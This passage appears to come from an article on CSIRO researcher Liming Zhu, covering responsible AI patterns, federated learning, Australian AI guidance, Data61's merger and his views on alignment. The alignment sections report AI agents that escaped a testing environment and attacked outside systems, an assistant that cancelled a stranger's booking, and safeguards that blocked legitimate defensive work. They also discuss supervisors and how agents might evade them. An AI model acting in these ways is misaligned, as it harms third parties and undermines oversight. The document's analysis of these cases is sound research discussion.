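CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher* describes one product pattern, based on the principle that AI systems should support people's capacity to decide for themselves. The pattern adds a switch that lets users quickly turn the AI part of a system on or off when they need to. This moves the decision about when to use AI from the architect to the person operating the system.

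Several other features can support the switch. A human expert can approve or override decisions before the system carries them out, and a fallback can return the system to its previous state afterwards. A built-in guard can restrict the AI to conditions it was designed for, such as certain roads for a self-driving car. Users also need a channel for reporting bad decisions.

Switching lets users reject a decision they distrust, and they may trust the system more as a result. But the system then depends on the quality of its other parts, and repeated switching can impair a system that must react almost instantly. A related pattern is the digital twin, a simulation that can warn the user of a coming problem in time to switch the AI off. The known uses are all in vehicles: Tesla's driver assistance, Waymo's cars with safety drivers, and a Baidu minibus that returns to manual control when the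 staff member on board brakes.

An interviewee in the 2021 study had already raised a problem that the entry does not list. A drone may not react when its remote pilot flicks the switch to disable it, for instance because the radio link has failed. A team using this pattern would still have to design for that case.

### Accountable federated learning

The group used its blockchain research in one of its designs for responsible AI. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. For example, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own X-rays and sends only the parameters, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, to a central server. The server averages the parameters and sends back the improved model for another round. This protects patients' privacy, but if the shared model performs badly, it is hard to tell which hospital was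 responsible.

*Blockchain-based Trustworthy Federated Learning Architecture* (Lo, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which Zhu co-wrote, added a register kept by a smart contract. The models were too large to store on the blockchain, so the design used the off-chain data storage pattern from the group's 2018 collection. Each hospital records hashes of its model and its "data version", and the server records a hash of each shared model. An investigator can later see which participant submitted which model and check that the stored copy has not changed.

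The register cannot prove that the X-rays were genuine. The data version records only a time and the dataset's size, so a hospital could train on mislabelled images, or on a different set of the same size, and the register would not show it. Lo and colleagues had named the inability to check the X-rays as part of the problem, and their design does not solve it, though it helps identify whom to question.

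The register slowed the process only slightly. In tests on a blockchain that added a block every five seconds, a single upload took 2.3 seconds on average. When three participants uploaded one after another, the average was 5.9 seconds and the longest wait was about 16 seconds.

The second part of the design addressed fairness. Nearly half of the 21,220 X-rays showed normal lungs and only about 6% showed pneumonia, so a model could score well while often missing the rarer diseases. Lo and colleagues gave each image a weight equal to the total number of test images divided by the number in its class. The weight was 5,305 / 2,541 ≈ 2.1 for a normal image and 5,305 / 324 ≈ 16.4 for a pneumonia image, which made the model about eight times as likely to train on any given pneumonia image. They tested the method on two models in three groups of experiments:

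| Group and model | Test accuracy with usual sampling | With weighted sampling | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, ResNet50 | 82.34% | 82.53% | +0.19 |
| 1, GhostNet | 82.39% | 82.92% | +0.53 |
| 2, ResNet50 | 81.55% | 79.26% | −2.29 |
| 2, GhostNet | 81.49% | 84.90% | +3.41 |
| 3, ResNet50 | 64.28% | 75.76% | +11.48 |
| 3, GhostNet | 85.22% | 85.30% | +0.08 |

Accuracy rose in five of the six comparisons, but three of those gains were very small, and the largest came where the standard method had done unusually badly. In a separate test with equal numbers of each condition, the best model with weighted sampling also recognised more COVID-19 cases than the best one without it.

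The experiment tested the method under easier conditions than real use. Lo and colleagues shuffled public images and divided them evenly among three simulated hospitals, so all three had almost the same mix of diseases. Real hospitals can differ greatly in the patients they see, and the paper gave that difference as a main reason for the method.

### The keynote, the book and foundation models

In May 2023, Zhu gave a keynote at the International Conference on Software Engineering in Melbourne and published a two-page paper in the proceedings, *Software Engineering as the Linchpin of Responsible AI* (Zhu, 2023). The title makes much the same claim as Whittle's keynote a year earlier. Later in 2023, Lu, Zhu, Whittle and Xu published the pattern catalogue in a book, *Responsible AI: Best Practices for Creating Trustworthy AI Systems*.

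By then ChatGPT had drawn attention to foundation models, large general-purpose AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks. In *A Reference Architecture for Designing Foundation Model based Systems* (2023), Lu, Zhu, Xu, Zhenchang Xing and Whittle described how these models could change the structure of software. The foundation model would start as a connector, the role Xu and Zhu had given blockchain in 2016. A lender, for example, might first use a model to pass information between separate programs that read documents, check identities and assess risk. As models improved, one model could take over more of these programs' work until it made up almost the whole system.

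The group called this a moving boundary, because an architect cannot be sure which parts will remain separate. It also matters for safety, because an auditor can inspect the inputs and outputs of a separate risk program, but these may disappear when one opaque model does everything. The reference architecture set out the main design decisions and attached patterns for managing the risks. IEEE Software, a magazine for practitioners, later chose the work as its best paper of the year, according to CSIRO.

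The group soon turned to agents, AI systems that choose and carry out the steps toward a goal they are given. In *Towards Responsible Generative AI*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) proposed a reference architecture for agents and tested its completeness and usefulness by mapping it to two existing ones. This mapping can show that the architecture has a place for each part of a real agent, but not that agents built from it behave better. Yue Liu and Sin Kit Lo, who had led the federated learning paper, then led the *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (2024), which has 16 patterns for agents that break a goal into smaller ones and was published in a journal in 2025.

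### Criticism and evidence

The group started from a published criticism that principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI. *Towards Implementing Responsible AI* (2022), a short paper on the interviews, cites the work that has this criticism as its title. Zhu and colleagues summarised the case by saying that AI has a short history compared with medicine and lacks its professional norms, duties to the people it serves, means of holding practitioners to account, and proven methods for turning principles into practice.

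Patterns address the last point by offering methods, though not yet proven ones. They address the others less well. The catalogue includes regulation, certification and independent oversight, but a development team cannot create these unless a government or professional body acts first.

Sanderson and colleagues cited a review that found existing tools for putting principles into practice hard to use and too focused on a system's effects on individuals rather than on groups and society. They also favoured treating responsible design as a continuing process over completing a checklist. In *Connecting principles and practice*, Zhu (2023) agreed that ticking boxes could create a false sense of progress, but argued that a pattern also records its costs, its drawbacks and the situations it suits, so a team has to choose.

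That is an advantage over a bare list, but only if teams read the entries carefully. The online version, CSIRO's *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, also maps the patterns to the European Union's AI Act and to an international standard for managing AI. This helps companies find practices relevant to their obligations, but it could also encourage some to treat the catalogue as another checklist.

There is little evidence that using the patterns reduces harm. The known uses show that organisations have adopted similar practices, and the awards show that other specialists valued the research. The interviews show that practitioners wanted more help, but the interviews took place before the catalogue existed, so they cannot show whether it helped. CSIRO says that government and industry have "adopted or referenced" the group's frameworks, which could mean that they put the frameworks into practice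 or only cited them.

Lu and colleagues ended their catalogue paper with a plan to test the catalogue's usefulness and effectiveness in industrial projects. A direct test would compare similar projects with and without the patterns and count wrongful decisions, accidents or successful complaints. This would be difficult because serious failures are rare and careful organisations are more likely to adopt the patterns. The X-ray experiment came closest by measuring how often a model made mistakes, but it tested one technique in a simulation and involved no patients.

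## Head of Data61, its merger, and his views on AI safety, 2024 to 2026

### The Voluntary AI Safety Standard

In September 2024 the Australian government published the kind of practical advice that Zhu's group had found missing in 2021. The *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, consists of ten "guardrails", practices that any organisation supplying or using AI can adopt. It created no new legal duties, but nine of the guardrails closely matched the mandatory ones the government was then considering for high-risk uses of AI, so companies could prepare for a possible law.

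Most Australian businesses buy AI instead of building it, so the first version of the standard focused on buyers. For example, a bank following the standard when it bought a system to recommend which loans to approve would make a senior person accountable for the system. It would assess how the system could harm applicants, and repeat the assessment whenever the system or its use changed. It would check the quality and origin of the data, set pass criteria before testing, and keep monitoring the system after release. It would make sure staff could intervene, tell applicants that AI played a part in the decision, and give them a way to challenge it. The bank would also consult the people affected and keep records that outsiders could check. Its contract with the supplier would cover much of this, since the supplier knows more about how the model works.

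The department linked the actions in *The 10 guardrails* to Australia's eight AI ethics principles, which Zhu's group had also used in its interviews and its crop-yield example. The standard is mainly for managers, while the group's pattern catalogue also covers software design.

The government revised its advice after a year. The National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) condenses the ten guardrails into six practices: decide who is accountable, understand impacts, manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. It also gives more help to companies that develop AI. The centre, which began inside Data61 and had since moved to the department, calls the guidance the first update to the standard. The law firm Allens told clients in *Governance doesn't stand still* (2025) that the guidance also replaces the standard. The department has kept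 the old standard online with a notice pointing to the guidance, so a company starting now would reasonably follow the new version.

CSIRO credits Zhu with contributing to the 2024 standard but does not specify what he wrote or advised. According to CSIRO's *Collaboration with the National AI Centre*, Data61's Privacy Technology Group led the work on two sections of the 2025 guidance about transparency and explainability, meaning how organisations tell people what an AI system does and why it produced a result. The account does not mention Zhu, although privacy was among the fields his program covered. The Gradient Institute, an Australian AI research body, reported in *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard* that it had also given expert advice on both 2024 documents.

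### Advisory posts and a second book with Bass

CSIRO lists Zhu as Australia's representative on the expert advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment of advanced AI chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It also says he has worked on AI risks and accountability for the OECD and contributed to ISO's AI standards.

In Australia, according to the same profile, he contributed to guidance on AI assurance, which means gathering evidence that a system meets its requirements. He also worked on guidance about marking AI-generated content with visible labels and with watermarks, which can be hidden signals that software detects.

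These claims come from biographies of Zhu, which are weaker evidence than the bodies' own membership lists. The speaker page at ASPI, an Australian security think tank, closely follows CSIRO's wording, so it adds little confirmation. InformIT's *Liming Zhu*, a publisher's biography, also lists him as a member of the OECD group and ISO committees, and adds a National AI Centre think tank on responsible AI. None of the three biographies gives examples of advice that these bodies took from him.

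Zhu is also on the leadership team of the Responsible AI Research Centre. Aaron Quigley, who was Data61's deputy director when the centre began, says in *2025 Sydney, Australia* that the South Australian government, the University of Adelaide and CSIRO fund it.

In 2025 Zhu published *Engineering AI Systems: Architecture and DevOps Essentials* with Len Bass, Qinghua Lu and Ingo Weber. He had written the 2015 DevOps book with Bass and Weber, and the new book applies the same combination of design and operations to AI. CSIRO describes it as a case for rigorous methods of building, deploying, operating and governing AI systems. Operations matter even more for AI than for ordinary software, because a model can become less accurate as the world changes, even if its code stays the same.

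His research in these years extended beyond responsible AI. Two papers on which he was the last of five authors won distinguished paper awards in 2025. One concerned "unlearnable" data, which the owner alters so that a model trained on it without permission learns little of use. The other was about identifying a user's actions from a screen recording. A 2024 CSIRO report that he co-wrote connected AI assessment to the environmental, social and governance criteria that many investors apply to companies.

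### Whittle's departure and the merger

Data61 had been shrinking for more than a year when Zhu took charge. A one-off pandemic grant of $454 million to CSIRO ran out in 2023–24. In March 2024, Data61's leaders warned staff that a shortfall could reduce its operations by up to 20 per cent, according to the CSIRO Staff Association, the agency's union. The union says managers then denied for months that they planned to cut jobs at Data61.

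Quigley left for the Australian National University in October 2025. Jon Whittle and Marcus Zipper, the head of CSIRO's manufacturing research, both left on 14 November. Information Age reported that two senior executives had told staff Zhu would become acting director of Data61. The executives credited Whittle with building the country's largest responsible AI team and said the team had helped shape government guidance. CSIRO gave no reason for the departures in its public comment, and neither man responded to the outlet's questions.

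CSIRO announced new priorities that month after an 18-month review. SBS's *'Critical inflection point'* lists AI, quantum technology, clean energy, climate change and biosecurity among them. By 18 November the agency had marked 350 positions for redundancy, on top of 818 job losses already announced. Zhu took over an AI unit that had lost many of its people just as CSIRO made AI a priority.

The union says Data61 has lost 120 staff since July 2024. It lists 59 resignations, 42 fixed-term contracts that CSIRO did not renew, 10 casual workers and 7 retirements, which add up to 118. Early-career researchers were the largest group by position, at 28. The union calls these losses "shadow cuts", which describes the unrenewed contracts better than the resignations, although a resignation also shrinks a unit if nobody fills the post.

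According to the union, CSIRO acknowledged the figure of 120 in November 2025, hours before a Senate hearing. A CSIRO spokesperson later declined to confirm it to the news site InnovationAus. *Chapter 3* of a Senate committee report cites the union's figure and its estimate that this was roughly 20 per cent of Data61's workforce, which would mean Data61 had about 600 people before the losses.

In April 2026 CSIRO told staff that it would merge Data61 with Manufacturing into a research unit called Technology, which it expected to begin in May. It argued that the two units faced similar difficulties because both had to do their own research while helping other parts of CSIRO apply technology. It said a single unit could set priorities for both and deal with outside partners in a more coordinated way. In a May newsletter, CSIRO (2026) said it would phase out the Data61 name gradually.

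The union described the change as the scrapping of Data61 after two years of budget pressure. CSIRO's stated reasons covered only better coordination, but a merger can also make it easier to save money, so the two accounts are compatible. CSIRO's chief executive, Doug Hilton, did not rule out job cuts when the Canberra Times asked him in July. Staff had heard that as many as 140 roles could be at risk. Hilton said that CSIRO had made no decision about those roles and could move people with AI skills into fields such as agriculture, critical minerals and biosecurity.

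By then the government had given CSIRO about $620 million in extra funding, mostly for buildings and equipment, according to the Canberra Times article reprinted by the CSIRO Staff Association. Hilton said the money made the agency much more stable, but it did not prevent further job cuts.

CSIRO's profile dates Zhu's leadership of Data61 only to 2025–2026 and omits the word "acting", but by 17 August 2026 the agency was calling him a research director. He therefore led the unit for nine months at most, and for about six if he stopped when the merger was due to begin. He had too little time to set a new direction, particularly with a merger under discussion from late November.

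Technology belongs to a larger sector that also runs CSIRO's telescopes, research ship and scientific collections. CSIRO's *Chief Executive and Executive Team* lists Rob Hough, a geoscientist, as the sector's executive director. CSIRO advertised that post in July 2026 in *Executive Director Technology, National Facilities and Collections* (2026).

### Why more rules are not enough

In August 2026 Zhu returned to the value alignment problem, now usually called AI alignment, in an article for The Conversation. CSIRO republished it as *The decades‑old 'AI alignment problem' has finally become a reality* (2026). Zhu traces the problem to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in the journal Science about machines that pursue the wrong purpose. He argues that it has become a practical problem because people now give AI agents a goal and let them work out how to achieve it.

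His main example is a test by the American company OpenAI, in which agents left their testing environment and attacked another company's systems to find the answers. This is a case of specification gaming, which means meeting the measurable objective while defeating the purpose of the task. Zhu also uses it to explain instrumental goals, the intermediate steps that help an agent reach its final goal. He writes that access to more systems was useful for solving the test problems, though the agents had no desire for power.

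His everyday example is an Australian's AI assistant that cancelled a stranger's gym booking to move its user up a waiting list. Zhu accepts that rules against cancelling other people's bookings help, but the people who write such rules cannot foresee every way a capable agent may find to reach its goal. The 2021 chapter by Zhu and colleagues made a similar point about side effects that developers cannot list in advance.

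An agent can follow even a clear rule only if it knows when the rule applies. During an evaluation by Anthropic, another American AI company, agents attacked real systems in what was supposed to be a simulation. A rule against attacking real companies would not have stopped an agent that treated its target as part of the exercise.

Safeguards can also block legitimate requests. Hugging Face asked other AI models to help analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. A request that is legitimate from a security team can be dangerous from a criminal. Zhu concludes that alignment depends on the situation and on who has the right to ask for what.

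He therefore asks how much judgement developers should build into the model and how much should come from a separate system that supervises it.

### One AI supervising another

Zhu's article discusses one proposal for such a supervisor, Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI. Unlike an agent, Scientist AI would have no goals of its own and would only estimate what is true and what an action is likely to cause. An operator could use it to check agents, for example by blocking any action that it estimated had more than a one in a thousand chance of causing serious harm. Because Scientist AI would not be trying to complete the agent's task, it would have no reason to overlook a harmful shortcut.

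Zhu sees the attraction of checking an agent's plan, which can be much easier than anticipating all the plans it might produce. Few people would have predicted that a booking assistant would cancel a stranger's reservation, but anyone reading a plan that included this step would see the problem.

This advantage depends on the agent giving a complete and honest plan. An agent may leave out a step, or change course after the supervisor approves the plan. Some plans are also hard to judge from the text alone. "Connect to this server" is harmless in a simulation but could be a crime outside it, so a supervisor that received the same wrong information as Anthropic's agents could have approved the attack.

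Zhu accepts that an AI supervisor can be wrong and argues that alignment cannot depend on making one AI perfectly trustworthy. He and his colleagues want to combine AI supervisors with fixed software rules, cyber-security controls, monitoring, reversible actions, and human approval for critical steps. He calls this approach sociotechnical because people and organisations are part of the safety system. CSIRO is working with the Australian AI Safety Institute on one part of the problem, but he does not say which.

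Several parts of this plan, such as human approval and a fallback that restores an earlier state, resemble patterns from the group's catalogue. He also spoke about oversight in his keynote, "Designing for Meaningful Oversight: Human and Organisational Agency in Multimodal AI Systems", at a 2025 conference on how people interact with computers through speech, images and other channels. Like the article, the title refers to the part organisations play in oversight alongside individuals.

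### How much do combined safeguards help?

The value of a second check depends on whether it catches what the first one misses. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of harmful actions. The share that gets past both is:

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those misses that the second also misses

If the two checks fail independently, the second misses 10% of what the first lets through, so the combined miss rate is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%. If they fail on exactly the same cases, the second check adds nothing and the combined miss rate is still 10%.

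| Share of the first check's misses that the second also misses | Missed by both | Out of 1,000 harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent failures) | 1% | 10 |
| 50% | 5% | 50 |
| 100% (identical failures) | 10% | 100 |

Two AI supervisors built on the same model would probably share many blind spots, as would any two checks that rely on the same description of the situation. A control that cuts an agent off from the internet does not have to judge whether an action is harmful. Zhu's mixture of human, AI and ordinary software safeguards is therefore more promising than several copies of one kind. His article does not measure how often such safeguards fail together, which would determine how well the approach works.

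Tests on ordinary mistakes could also make the safeguards look more independent than they are. A persistent agent keeps trying until something works, so it may find the few cases that all the safeguards miss.

More checks also block more legitimate work. If each of two independent checks wrongly stops 5% of harmless actions, together they stop 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or nearly 10%. Hugging Face's experience shows how harmful such errors can be in an emergency. Sending every doubtful case to a person would correct some of these errors, but people who must approve hundreds of requests a day may stop reading carefully. Zhu's proposal limits this burden by reserving human approval for critical steps. Reversible actions also reduce the damage when all the checks fail. For example, a gym can restore a cancelled booking, although nobody can take back data that a thief has copied.

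Zhu ends on the hopeful point that people using AI can inspect the means it uses, watch what happens and intervene, whereas people in the old stories about wishes had one chance to word them correctly. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this hope for AI that far surpasses humans. They argue that developers training such systems cannot determine what the systems will end up pursuing, and that nobody would be able to correct the first serious failure. They want governments to halt the development of superhuman AI.

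The two positions differ mainly on whether safeguards will keep working as agents improve. Zhu's position is stronger for today's assistants, whose mistakes people can usually notice and often repair. But the OpenAI incident he cites to show that alignment is urgent also raises doubts about his remedy, because the agents escaped a testing environment that was itself a safeguard.

### Who should control the supervisor?

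Lastly, Zhu asks whether the company that makes an AI system should also control the system that supervises it. He argues that organisations and countries answer for the outcome, so they may have to run the supervision on their own terms and not depend on a foreign company for it. The Hugging Face case supports his argument, since another company's safeguards hindered a firm that was defending its own systems.

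Under local control, a business that can adjust its supervisor may loosen the checks when they slow down profitable work, so someone outside the business would still have to inspect them. A government would also need experts who understand the agents well enough to supervise them, and perhaps access that an overseas maker is unwilling to give. CSIRO, Zhu's employer, would be an obvious place to do this work in Australia, so it has an interest in the argument and its staffing is relevant. In April 2026, the week after CSIRO told staff about the merger, a Senate inquiry acknowledged that CSIRO's job cuts put Australia's sovereign capability at risk, but did not recommend more funding.
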